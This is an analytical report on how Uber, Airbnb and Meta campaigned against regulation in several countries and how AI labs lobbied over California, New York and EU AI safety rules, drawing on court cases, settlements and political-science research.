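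Under the bill, the treasurer could designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate with news publishers. If they could not agree on a price, each side would make one final offer and a panel would choose one. The panel normally could not pick a figure in the middle, so an extreme offer would be risky for either side. Facebook objected that publishers chose to post their stories, and that news made up less than 4% of what people saw in their feeds.

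Google threatened to withdraw its search engine but then started signing deals. Facebook carried out its threat on 18 February 2021, the day after the lower house passed the bill. It stopped Australians from seeing or sharing any news, and people elsewhere from seeing posts by Australian publishers.

The block also took down pages unrelated to news publishing, including those of state health departments, the Bureau of Meteorology, a fire service, charities and women's shelters. Australia was due to begin its Covid vaccinations four days later. Facebook first blamed the bill's broad definition of news, and later said a technical error had affected government pages.

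In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported on documents and testimony that whistleblowers had given to American and Australian authorities. According to the whistleblowers, Facebook had used a crude test to decide which pages were news publishers and had started the block before it had an appeals process. They alleged that it wanted the disruption as leverage. Facebook denied this and said the documents showed that it had meant to exempt government pages. The messages leave little doubt that executives were pleased with the outcome, since one congratulated the team on landing exactly where the company had wanted.

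Five days after the block began, the government offered these amendments:

- Before designating a platform, the treasurer would have to consider whether it had already helped Australian journalism through private deals.
- The government would have to give a platform a month's notice of designation.
- The two sides would have to try mediation before going to the panel.
- A platform could pay some publishers more than others without breaking the code's rule against discrimination.

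The promise to consider private deals mattered most, because Facebook could avoid the code altogether by paying enough publishers of its choice. Facebook agreed to restore news, and parliament passed the law on 25 February.

The arrangement brought in a lot of money for three years. Google and Facebook signed more than 30 agreements, which Rod Sims, then head of the competition regulator, thought were worth over A$200 million a year. Facebook refused to deal with the public broadcaster SBS or The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. The treasurer never designated either platform, so the code's legal duties never applied to anyone.

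In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals with news publishers, which were worth an estimated A$70 million a year. The government could have designated Meta then, but Meta could have escaped by blocking news again. In December 2024 ministers instead proposed a charge on large platforms, which a company could reduce by paying publishers but could not avoid by dropping news. Facebook's amendments had delayed the cost without settling the dispute.

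### Canada refuses to give way

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, copied much of the Australian code but left the government less room to exempt a platform that made its own deals. Meta started blocking news in Canada in August and kept blocking it after the law took effect in December. Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year, well below what officials had expected it to pay.

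The government criticised Meta for keeping the block in place while wildfires forced tens of thousands of people from their homes. It also stopped buying advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta did not lift the block. A year into the block, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that the country's news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two services. Nearly a third of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. Only about one in five Canadians knew the block existed.

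That last figure may explain why Meta could hold out. Uber's threat to leave Miami worked because riders would have noticed at once. Meta was removing news, which many of its users hardly missed, while the publishers the law was meant to help depended on Meta for readers.

### What the EU and Britain now require

The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to nearly all online services since February 2024. It keeps the e-Commerce Directive's protection for hosts and its ban on general monitoring, but adds duties. Every platform must let people report illegal content and must give reasons when it removes something. Most platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at children.

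Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and children's wellbeing. They must then reduce those risks, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in October 2023, goes further to protect children. Companies must assess and reduce the risk of users seeing illegal content. Since July 2025, sites that allow pornography or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders have also had to use effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

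So far, the penalties have been far below these limits. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter, partly because X's paid blue ticks misled users about whose identity it had checked. The US government condemned the fine, and later that month barred Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country. In Britain, Ofcom started with small firms. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its questions. 4chan refused to pay and has sued Ofcom in an American court.

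### Australia bans accounts for under-16s

Australia went further than either of them. In November 2024, Parliament passed a law setting a minimum age of 16 for social-media accounts, about a week after the government introduced the bill. The public had one day to comment. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop younger children from holding accounts. Parents cannot exempt their children, and neither parents nor children face any penalty. The ban covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, X, YouTube, Reddit, Kick and Twitch, according to McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*.

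About three-quarters of Australians supported the age ban in polls, so the companies had little hope of turning voters against it. YouTube won an exemption as an educational service. Its rivals complained, with TikTok calling it a sweetheart deal, and the government withdrew it in July 2025.

Meta's decision to stop paying news publishers may have made the ban more likely. In May 2024, two months after Meta announced the decision, News Corp's Australian newspapers launched a campaign to raise the minimum age to 16. But the ban had other causes too. Many parents were already worried, and the premier of South Australia said he had started work on a state law after his wife read *The Anxious Generation*, a best-selling book by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt.

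Early results of Australia's ban have been poor. A survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15 by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, found that 42.1% had an account on a restricted platform in March and April 2026, down by about a fifth from 52.4% before the ban. In the same survey, 81.5% had used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). The share with accounts is the better measure of whether companies are obeying the law, because the law restricts accounts and a child can still watch YouTube without one.

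A separate study in the British Medical Journal followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and found that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. About two-thirds had come across an age check, often one that only asked for their age. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reported that between 15% and 19% said they had used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, so the ban may have had a small effect on the older children it covers.

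The Australian government says platforms have removed more than 5 million accounts. Australia has only about 2 million children aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or unused.

Ministers blamed the companies. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese: "big tech are not doing enough to comply". The maximum fine has risen from A$49.5 million to A$109.2 million, and eSafety can now demand documents and question current and former employees. In October, Communications Minister Anika Wells said she expected eSafety to take Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to court, according to 凤凰网's summary of a Bloomberg interview, *违反未成年社交媒体禁令，澳大利亚将起诉脸书等五大平台* (2026).

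Without waiting for the results, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey had all moved towards similar laws by June 2026, Xinhua reported.

### How American states got round Section 230

Congress has not passed anything comparable. The Senate approved the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in July 2024, but Meta and other companies lobbied against it and the House never voted on it. States sued Meta instead. Section 230 protects a platform from liability for its users' posts, so state lawyers focused on features Meta had designed and its statements about safety.

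New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 after state investigators set up accounts posing as children. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Facebook and Instagram were, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In a second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid had to decide without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a claim that states have traditionally used against harms such as polluted rivers and blocked roads.

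Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right, such as access to clean air or water, but Judge Biedscheid ruled against the company in August. He compared its platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads, because families, schools, hospitals and the police all had to deal with the harm. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that he also ordered changes lasting five years, including monthly limits on teenagers' use, tighter controls on contact from adults and safeguards on Meta's AI chatbots.

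The two awards came to $942 million. Meta said it would appeal, and its share price barely moved, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). At its 2025 profit of about $60 billion, Meta would earn the money back in roughly six days.

A larger case went to trial in California that month, and Meta settled after about a week. It agreed to pay 47 states up to $17 billion over ten years, as Ortutay and Chan reported. Under-18s will have a default limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6am unless a parent changes the settings. Meta must also check ages, hide like counts from teenagers and pay for an independent auditor who can report concerns directly to the states, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

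The states will receive about $5.3 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and together pay the same amount. If they do, Meta's daily limit drops to one hour. This is clever bargaining because it gives almost every state a financial reason to pursue Meta's two main rivals for teenagers' attention. Meta could reasonably argue that limits on one company would just send teenagers to another. Even if Meta pays the full $17 billion, its annual payments will average less than 1% of its 2025 revenue.

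New Mexico's other case was about Cambridge Analytica. In September 2026 a jury found that Facebook had misled people about privacy and content moderation, and counted more than 43 million violations. It counted some misleading statements once for each of the state's 2.1 million residents, whether or not they used Facebook. The violations carried penalties of up to $5,000 each, or $219 billion in total, which Judge Francis Mathew reduced to $25 billion (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

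That is still nearly $12,000 for every person in New Mexico. The other states that had brought claims over the same scandal settled for a little over $460 million in total, CyberInsider reports. Meta's lawyers had argued for at most $3.4 billion and said the jury never found that any New Mexican had seen the statements or suffered from them, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). An appeal court may well cut the award. Even so, a company that spent years fighting off a national statute now faces penalties that depend heavily on which state sues it and how a jury calculates them.

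### Are the new rules badly aimed?

Critics of Australia's ban argue that it changes how children use social media without making it much safer. Children can still watch many of the same YouTube videos without an account, but they lose the parental controls and content limits of a supervised account. The list of platforms is also open to question, since it includes Reddit, which consists mostly of public discussions, but leaves out the gaming platform Roblox, where adults have used chat to groom children. Reddit has challenged the law in Australia's High Court, where its lawyer called the ban "ill thought out", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026).

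There is little evidence so far that the ban has pushed children towards services it doesn't cover, although some people expected it to. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reported that nearly 22% of the children eSafety surveyed were on Pinterest, which is exempt, but that the regulator found no significant change in their use of AI chatbots.

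Privacy is a stronger objection. A platform can't find the children among its users without checking adults too, and the checks create records that criminals want. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has made a similar complaint about Meta's American settlement, and says the settlement reduces young people's ability to speak and find information.

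Researchers also disagree about how much harm social media does. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the evidence did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. Some children clearly are seriously harmed, for example through sexual extortion. Those cases are a more direct argument for rules about who can contact children than for a ban on accounts.

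Britain's law fits poorly for a different reason. It covers more than 100,000 services, many of them tiny. Several hobby forums closed in 2025 because their volunteers didn't want the legal risk. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, went to court over rules that could put the encyclopedia in the same category as the biggest social networks and might force it to verify its volunteers' identities. It lost in August 2025, although the judge warned the government and Ofcom against hampering Wikipedia. VPNs can make a user appear to be in another country, and on the day the age checks began, one VPN provider said its British sign-ups had risen by more than 1,400%.

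Regulators reply that people are judging these laws too early. The Australian government compares its ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Some teenagers drink anyway, but few people take that as a reason to let shops sell them alcohol. According to the eSafety report, most of the children who kept their accounts could do so because the platforms' age checks were weak. eSafety's study will run for two years. The ban may also work better for children who are now seven or eight than for those who already had accounts, because the younger children will not lose friends by staying off.

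This is a good answer to the complaint that children are getting round the ban. If platforms were asking users to type in their age, the early surveys mostly measured how little the companies had done. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about privacy, because stricter enforcement would mean more age checks for adults. It is also a weaker answer to the complaint about Reddit, because stricter enforcement would not change which platforms the law covers.

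## What decides whether a company's campaign ends in favourable law or in backlash?

Companies did best where their users could vote for the officials making the decision, and where they had signed up many users before a court or ministry could stop them. Backlash was more likely once the argument turned to a harm that people cared about as parents, tenants or taxpayers, especially if opponents had a proposal ready. No single explanation fits every case. The companies made a lot of money even while losing some of these fights, so they may not have learned much from the backlash.

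### The three industries side by side

The table compares nine of the campaigns. Some of the later results came in less than five years.

| Company and tactic | Place | Short-term result | Later result | Fit between rule and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Lyft: leave the city, then lobby the state | Austin, Texas | Lost the 2016 vote | Returned in 2017 under a state law | Disputed: background checks, but no fingerprints |
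| Uber: in-app campaign against a cap | New York | City shelved the cap in 2015 | Cap and minimum driver pay in 2018 | Poor on traffic, better on pay |
| Uber and others: ballot measure | California | Won in 2020 | Court upheld contractor status in 2024 | Partial: some benefits, few employee protections |
| Uber: unlicensed drivers | Germany, Netherlands | Courts ruled against it within a year | Operates with licensed drivers | Mixed: vetted drivers, but less competition for taxis |
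| Uber: unlicensed drivers | Australia | Legal everywhere by 2018 | A$271.8 million settlement and a law on gig work | Fairly good: covers workers with little bargaining power |
| Airbnb: host clubs and a ballot campaign | San Francisco | Defeated a 75-night limit in 2015 | Lost about half its listings in 2018 | Good on unregistered lets |
| Airbnb: lawsuits and withheld data | New York | Delayed enforcement for years | No bookings for unregistered hosts since 2023 | Good on illegal lets, little effect on rents |
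| Facebook: call for mild rules, resist specific ones | United States | No general law from Congress | $17 billion settlement and $25 billion award in 2026 | Mixed: limits on design, but a crude count of violations |
| Facebook: block the news | Australia | Won amendments in 2021 | Stopped paying publishers; ministers proposed a charge | Poor: the code's duties never applied to anyone |

Early wins were a poor guide to later outcomes. Seven of the nine campaigns started well for the company, but six of those later led to stricter rules, large financial costs or, for Meta in Australia, a tougher proposal. Of the early wins, only California's Proposition 22 stayed mostly intact. In Texas, an early defeat became a lasting win. These are all famous fights, so the proportions may not hold for companies in general.

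### Does business win when nobody is watching?

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules for corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, and argued in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". When few voters follow an issue, politicians leave it to experts, many of whom work for the companies or owe their appointment to them, and the rules tend to suit business. When voters start paying attention, politicians worry more about what voters think and defer less to the experts. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), he added that groups with little money can win by getting the media to cover their issue.

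Some broader evidence for this comes from the EU. *When and why does business lose* looked at the positions of more than 1,000 companies and interest groups on 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business did worse overall than citizens' groups, but it could protect its interests when there was little conflict or when the European Parliament had a limited role. The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* reports that citizens' groups have an advantage in setting the EU's agenda only if they attract media attention.

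The platform cases only partly support the idea that public attention hurts business. Australia's age ban was popular and widely discussed, and the companies could not stop it. Meta could keep news off its services in Canada partly because most Canadians never noticed. But Uber won in Miami and in New York in 2015 by drawing as much public attention as it could.

These results may be compatible, because a single law can contain both loud questions, which the public cares about, and quiet ones, which it mostly ignores. Riders cared far more about whether Uber could operate than about its insurance. Wen, Walker and Yue found that lobbying was associated with looser safety rules, which fits Culpepper's argument about quiet questions. On loud questions, the outcome depends partly on which side the public supports.

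### When users protect a company, and when they stop

Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, attribute Uber's victories in public political fights to what they call platform power. People come to rely on a service in their daily routine, and many politicians never try to take it away because they expect trouble if they do. The company benefits even if it doesn't lobby or threaten to move jobs elsewhere. This power depends on customers both loving and needing the service, a combination most older companies lacked. People needed US Steel but didn't love it, for example, and could manage without Lego, which they love.

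This protection can disappear if users learn that the company's interests conflict with their own. In one poll after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, 56% of Americans named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least. Google came second with 5%. California passed a privacy law soon afterwards.

It can also disappear when people start to think as citizens instead of customers. Denmark's largest union paid for comic videos about a man called Poul Uberman, who praised Uber until his colleagues, or his mother-in-law in her nursing home, pointed out what it was doing to the welfare state. The videos got more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber left Denmark in 2017.

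Users are less help to a company when they can't vote for the people making the decision. Airbnb therefore took its disputes with Barcelona and Paris to the EU, where it could claim to speak for travellers across Europe. Courts and independent regulators are harder to sway, because users can't vote them out. In 2015 Facebook spent $45 million promoting Free Basics, which would have given Indians free access to a limited set of online services, and urged people to support it in a public consultation. The telecoms regulator complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll", and in February 2016 it ruled against the plan.

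This theory fits New York, where the argument over Uber moved from waiting times in 2015 to traffic and taxi drivers' suicides in 2018. It may also help explain Australia's age ban, since the users who stood to lose their accounts were too young to vote, but their parents could.

However, the theory is easy to fit to either outcome after the event. If Uber wins, one can say its users were thinking as customers, and if it loses, that they were thinking as citizens. Culpepper and Thelen cite an experiment in Japan in which prompting people to think as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9%, but they have no similar measurements from the fights over Uber or Airbnb.

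Culpepper and Thelen doubted that unorganised consumers would stay angry for long, and expected courts and competition authorities to impose the most lasting limits on platforms. The UK Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on Uber drivers and the 2026 American judgments against Meta support this, although courts may still overturn some of the Meta judgments. But elected politicians passed New York's Local Law 18 and Australia's age ban, so Culpepper and Thelen seem to have underestimated legislatures.

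### Buying time

A company needs time to build up the users who will later protect it. *Stalling the State* (Mazur and Serafin, 2022) examines how Uber got that time in Poland, using court records, press reports, parliamentary debates and observations of drivers' trials in Cracow. It argues that Uber and its allies in government deliberately slowed the state down. While enforcement stalled, Uber gained users, which made it harder for politicians to act against the company and helped it get a milder law.

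They describe five ways of stalling:

- **Avoiding legal categories.** Uber registered its Polish company as an advertising intermediary and later as a business consultancy.
- **Wasting inspectors' time.** When Cracow began sting operations in 2016, Uber deactivated the officials' apps and restricted their credit cards, so the city had to order new cards.
- **Dragging out trials.** Uber advised drivers to refuse fines and paid for their lawyers. One lawyer had the court ask Uber Poland whether the driver had actually received any money. After a delay of weeks, Uber Poland answered that it was just an advertising company.
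- **Delaying new laws.** In 2017 the infrastructure ministry proposed a law that would have let the state block Uber's app. Two deputy prime ministers opposed it, and parliament passed a weaker version in April 2019.
- **Complying late.** The new law gave companies until April 2020 to register. Uber missed the deadline, which the government then extended because of Covid, and complied that September.

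Uber claimed about 350,000 Polish users in late 2016 and 4.5 million in 2021. Even if those figures are inexact, the growth was clearly large. The final law also dropped an exam that cities could have required drivers to take and that many Uber drivers would have struggled to pass.

Uber had a lot of help in Poland, and a company without such allies might have run out of time. Jarosław Gowin, a deputy prime minister, had tried to deregulate taxis in 2012 and failed after drivers protested. By delaying the new law, he got much of what he had wanted without another fight. The American ambassador also wrote to the infrastructure minister to oppose the law.

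Germany also supports the argument, because the courts there stopped UberPop within months, leaving Uber little time to gain users. Airbnb's experience in New York fits the argument less well, because years of delay ended in one of the strictest laws anywhere. Delay probably leads to a milder law only when the users a company gains in the meantime can vote where the law is made.

### Opponents who stay for the next fight

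Delay also gives opponents time to organise. Groups threatened by the same company may set up a joint campaign, which can still have money, staff and contacts when the next opportunity comes. In New York, Airbnb faced Share Better, a $3 million campaign that brought together hotel unions, hotel owners, tenants, older residents and affordable-housing advocates, groups that did not often work together.

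California's privacy law shows how much one persistent opponent can do. Culpepper and the political scientist Taeku Lee recount the case in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026), a podcast interview about their book *Billionaire Backlash*. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was collecting signatures for a ballot measure on privacy when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. Legislators expected his measure to pass, so in 2018 they passed their own law, which they could amend later. Technology companies immediately began trying to weaken it. In 2020 Mactaggart proposed a second measure that let the legislature strengthen the law but not weaken it, and about 56% of voters approved it.

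The companies also kept fighting. Culpepper said that Amazon wrote a much milder bill for Virginia, and that the industry promoted weak laws in other states to keep California's from becoming the national standard. Twenty states now have privacy laws, and California's is by far the strongest.

Opponents' persistence helps only at the level of government that decides the issue next. Uber's opponents in Austin won the city vote but were too weak in the state legislature to preserve the result. The effect of persistence is also hard to separate from the effect of the underlying problem, because New York's high rents gave tenants' groups a reason to keep campaigning whatever Airbnb did.

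### Disclosures

Leaks and subpoenas can hurt a company by showing that it said one thing in public and another in private. Politicians who have been defending the company then become embarrassed to support it, and a stalled bill may pass.

Culpepper's best example comes from banking. In 2010 a Senate committee led by Carl Levin obtained about two million emails from Goldman Sachs, which apparently assumed nobody would read them all. Levin's staff found employees crudely describing how bad an investment was while the bank was selling it to clients. Within days, Republicans stopped blocking the financial reform bill before Congress, though they still disliked it.

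In other cases, the timing of a scandal mattered a great deal. When Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data from technology companies, the European Parliament was already considering the GDPR. Lobbyists had been filling the bill with exceptions, but the scandal helped turn it into one of the world's strictest privacy laws. The United States had no bill ready, and by the time the Obama administration produced one, it had softened the proposal so much in talks with industry that privacy advocates no longer wanted it.

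Disclosures change public opinion less when people already see an issue through party loyalty. In 2015 journalists reported that Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming accurately decades earlier, while the company stressed the uncertainty in public. In survey experiments, reading about this made people in Britain, France and Germany want more climate regulation. It had the same effect on American Democrats but not on Republicans. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, left-leaning American media blamed weak regulation and right-leaning media blamed the founder's morals, so the public never agreed on a remedy.

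Culpepper and Lee surveyed nearly 70,000 people in six countries and found that real news stories about corporate scandals generally increased support for regulation. Stories about individual victims did not increase support more than plain accounts of what a company had done. These experiments measure only opinion, and a change in opinion is far from enough to produce a new law. Lee accepted that the average effect of all scandals might be small.

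Of the disclosures about platforms, Frances Haugen's documents had the clearest effect, because they were recent and state attorneys general could act on them. The Uber Files mostly described the conduct of managers who had already left, which made that conduct easier for Uber to disown. None of this evidence shows that hypocrisy itself caused the backlash. People were angry about Cambridge Analytica mainly because of what had happened to their data, and they might have been just as angry if Facebook had never praised privacy.

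Companies can also wait for a scandal to pass. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, he repeatedly promised to send members answers later. Facebook sent the answers two months later, when far fewer people were paying attention.

### Did aggression pay anyway?

An executive looking at these cases could reasonably decide to do the same thing again. Uber provided 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter of 2026 and made $1.4 billion in operating income (secwatch.observer, *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B*, 2026). It operates in most of the countries that banned UberPop. In the same quarter, Airbnb's revenue rose 19% to $4.87 billion (24/7 Wall St., *Airbnb Q3 2026*, 2026), and its profit was $1.89 billion (dpa-AFX, *Airbnb, Inc. Profit Advances In Q3*, 2026). An average of 3.6 billion people used Meta's services each day in June 2026.

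Most of the penalties look small next to these figures. Uber now earns enough to cover its Australian settlement in about 12 days. But its legal costs can still be noticeable. Smith (2025) reported in *Uber says ‘unpredictable’ issues involving ‘legal proceedings or governmental investigations’* a charge of $479 million in one quarter, about a third of Uber's operating income in the same quarter a year later.

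Launching illegally pays if the increase in a company's chance of ending up with a legal business, multiplied by what that business would be worth, is greater than the fines and legal fees. If the business would be worth $50 billion and the fines and fees would total $500 million, the launch pays if it raises that chance by more than one percentage point. This calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, so a launch that pays for the company could still be bad for the public.

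Investors seem to reason in a similar way. Mazur and Serafin note that Facebook's shares fell by 6.77% when the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. The shares reached their highest price in nearly a year in July 2019, when the company was fined $5 billion over the scandal. Investors may have feared an unpredictable scandal more than a fine of known size.

Strict laws may also be less damaging to companies than they look, because a company that loses the vote on a law may still do well when officials apply it. *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* argues that Google and Meta used their superior knowledge of their own systems to shape the EU's Digital Services Act between 2020 and 2022. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) describes pressure on EU enforcement from industry, member states and trade negotiations.

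These companies' profits show that they survived their fights, but not that aggression caused their success. Uber's European business grew again after it switched to licensed drivers, and it might have grown sooner if it had used them from the start. Penalties can also become much larger. New Mexico's $25 billion award equals about five months of Meta's 2025 profit, so if it survives appeal, other companies will have to take state lawsuits more seriously.

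Even so, the argument casts doubt on the common assumption that companies will avoid tactics that provoke backlash. A company may gain years of growth from a campaign and leave the companies that come after it to face the stricter rules, as Uber largely did with New York's licence freeze.

### Limits of the comparison

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of research on companies that failed. Researchers study Uber because it became enormous, but they rarely write case studies of start-ups that broke the law and soon went bankrupt. If there were many such start-ups, aggression works less often than the case studies suggest. Mazur and Serafin acknowledge this problem and call for research on companies that stalled regulation and lost, and on those that gained power without stalling.

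Countries also differ in their taxi associations, courts, unions, welfare systems and local government powers, and a handful of countries is too few to work out how much each difference contributed. Comparisons that hold more things constant are stronger. The same EU court treated Uber and Airbnb differently because the businesses worked differently, and Meta blocked news in both Australia and Canada with different results. Even the Meta comparison doesn't hold everything constant, because the two disputes were two years apart.

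Public opinion of technology companies was also changing over this period, so some of what looks like a reaction to one company's tactics may be part of a wider turn against the industry. Nearly all the later results in the table date from 2018 or after, but the timing of that turn is unclear. In the surveys that Culpepper and Thelen cite, trust in the technology sector was 75% in 2014 and still 74% in 2018, even though many people had by then lost trust in Facebook. Since then, several European governments have moved towards age limits for social media without having experienced a news block, which suggests that Australia might have done the same even if its news had not been blocked.

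## How have AI labs tried to shape safety laws?

AI labs have mostly used lobbyists, access to governors and appeals for national rules, while Uber relied on illegal launches and user petitions. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's first AI safety bill in 2024, while Anthropic negotiated changes and then gave it lukewarm support. California and New York later passed milder laws. Attempts to get Congress to override state AI laws failed in 2025, and OpenAI began helping states pass laws it could accept. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules, though it still opposed a stricter bill in Massachusetts.

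### Where each company stood

The table covers two California bills, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | EU code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked to comply through federal or EU commitments | Wanted it to match California's law | Signed |
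| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautious support | Endorsed | Early doubts, later endorsed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | No endorsement | No known endorsement | Signed, with objections |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once it was law | Co-founded a group that advertised against it | Refused |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Raised constitutional objections | Raised constitutional objections | Not a model developer |

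### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state attorney general could have sued a company that failed to take reasonable care and caused a catastrophe.

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener about his AI safety bill, SB 1047. Kwon argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving, because it applied to any company doing business in the state. He added that the industry had wrongly made the same prediction about California's privacy law.

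Unlike Uber's threat to leave Austin, OpenAI's warning was about jobs and investment, which matter more to a governor than to someone using ChatGPT.

Meta objected that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, because the original developer might be liable for what others did with them. Andreessen Horowitz said it would hurt start-ups. Anthropic asked for less enforcement before harm occurred and for the removal of a proposed new regulator. Wiener accepted several of its requests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain.

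Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, saying that a law based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models used in dangerous settings. That was probably not his main concern, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group whose report informed SB 53. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* points out that one of the group's three leaders, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, also ran a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz had backed. That is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that she wrote the report to suit the firm.

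### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 dropped most of what the companies had disliked in SB 1047 and focused on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote. Amodei said he still preferred a uniform federal standard, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

OpenAI took a less direct approach. On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's Lehane wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had already done both, so it might have had little more to do under the state law. The EU code contains serious safety commitments, but a federal agreement is a much weaker substitute, because a company can negotiate its terms in private and a later administration can let it lapse.

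According to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, Andreessen Horowitz's policy and legal chiefs argued that many state AI bills risked exceeding states' constitutional power over interstate commerce. Trade groups also pressed for changes. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections before passing it.

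New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after negotiating a weaker version. The original would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The final version dropped that ban and copied much of California's law.

Field (2025) reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities, had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against the bill. Meta and IBM founded the group. The advertisements may have reached more than two million people, but such a small campaign probably mattered less than the private talks with Hochul.

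OpenAI seems to have had the most influence in those talks. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Lehane said that he and his colleagues had been especially successful in shaping both states' laws through their governors. He said Newsom and Hochul worried that their states would lose part of the AI economy if the laws were too strict. Nathan Calvin, a critic of OpenAI who works at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, also thinks the company weakened both laws. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions. Lehane had reason to exaggerate his success, but lobbyists and their opponents rarely agree so closely about what happened.

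### Europe: from a threat to leave to a code of practice

The EU AI Act began mainly as a law about high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, according to documents that TIME later published. The final law instead set separate duties for developers of these models, which was close to what OpenAI had wanted. But the French, German and Italian governments had also fought for lighter rules, partly to protect European developers.

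In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the proposed AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The threat was not very credible, since leaving would have left a market of about 450 million people to OpenAI's rivals.

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its new models that handled images as well as text, because it considered regulation there unpredictable. Its licence later barred EU-based companies from using some of these models. Meta mainly objected to privacy law, which limited its use of Europeans' posts as training data. Like its news block in Canada, withholding the models did the company little harm but put little public pressure on politicians.

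The EU published its code of practice in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Google signed too but warned that the AI Act and the code could slow the use of AI in Europe. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still had to obey the Act, so by refusing it mainly lost a simpler way to show that it was complying.

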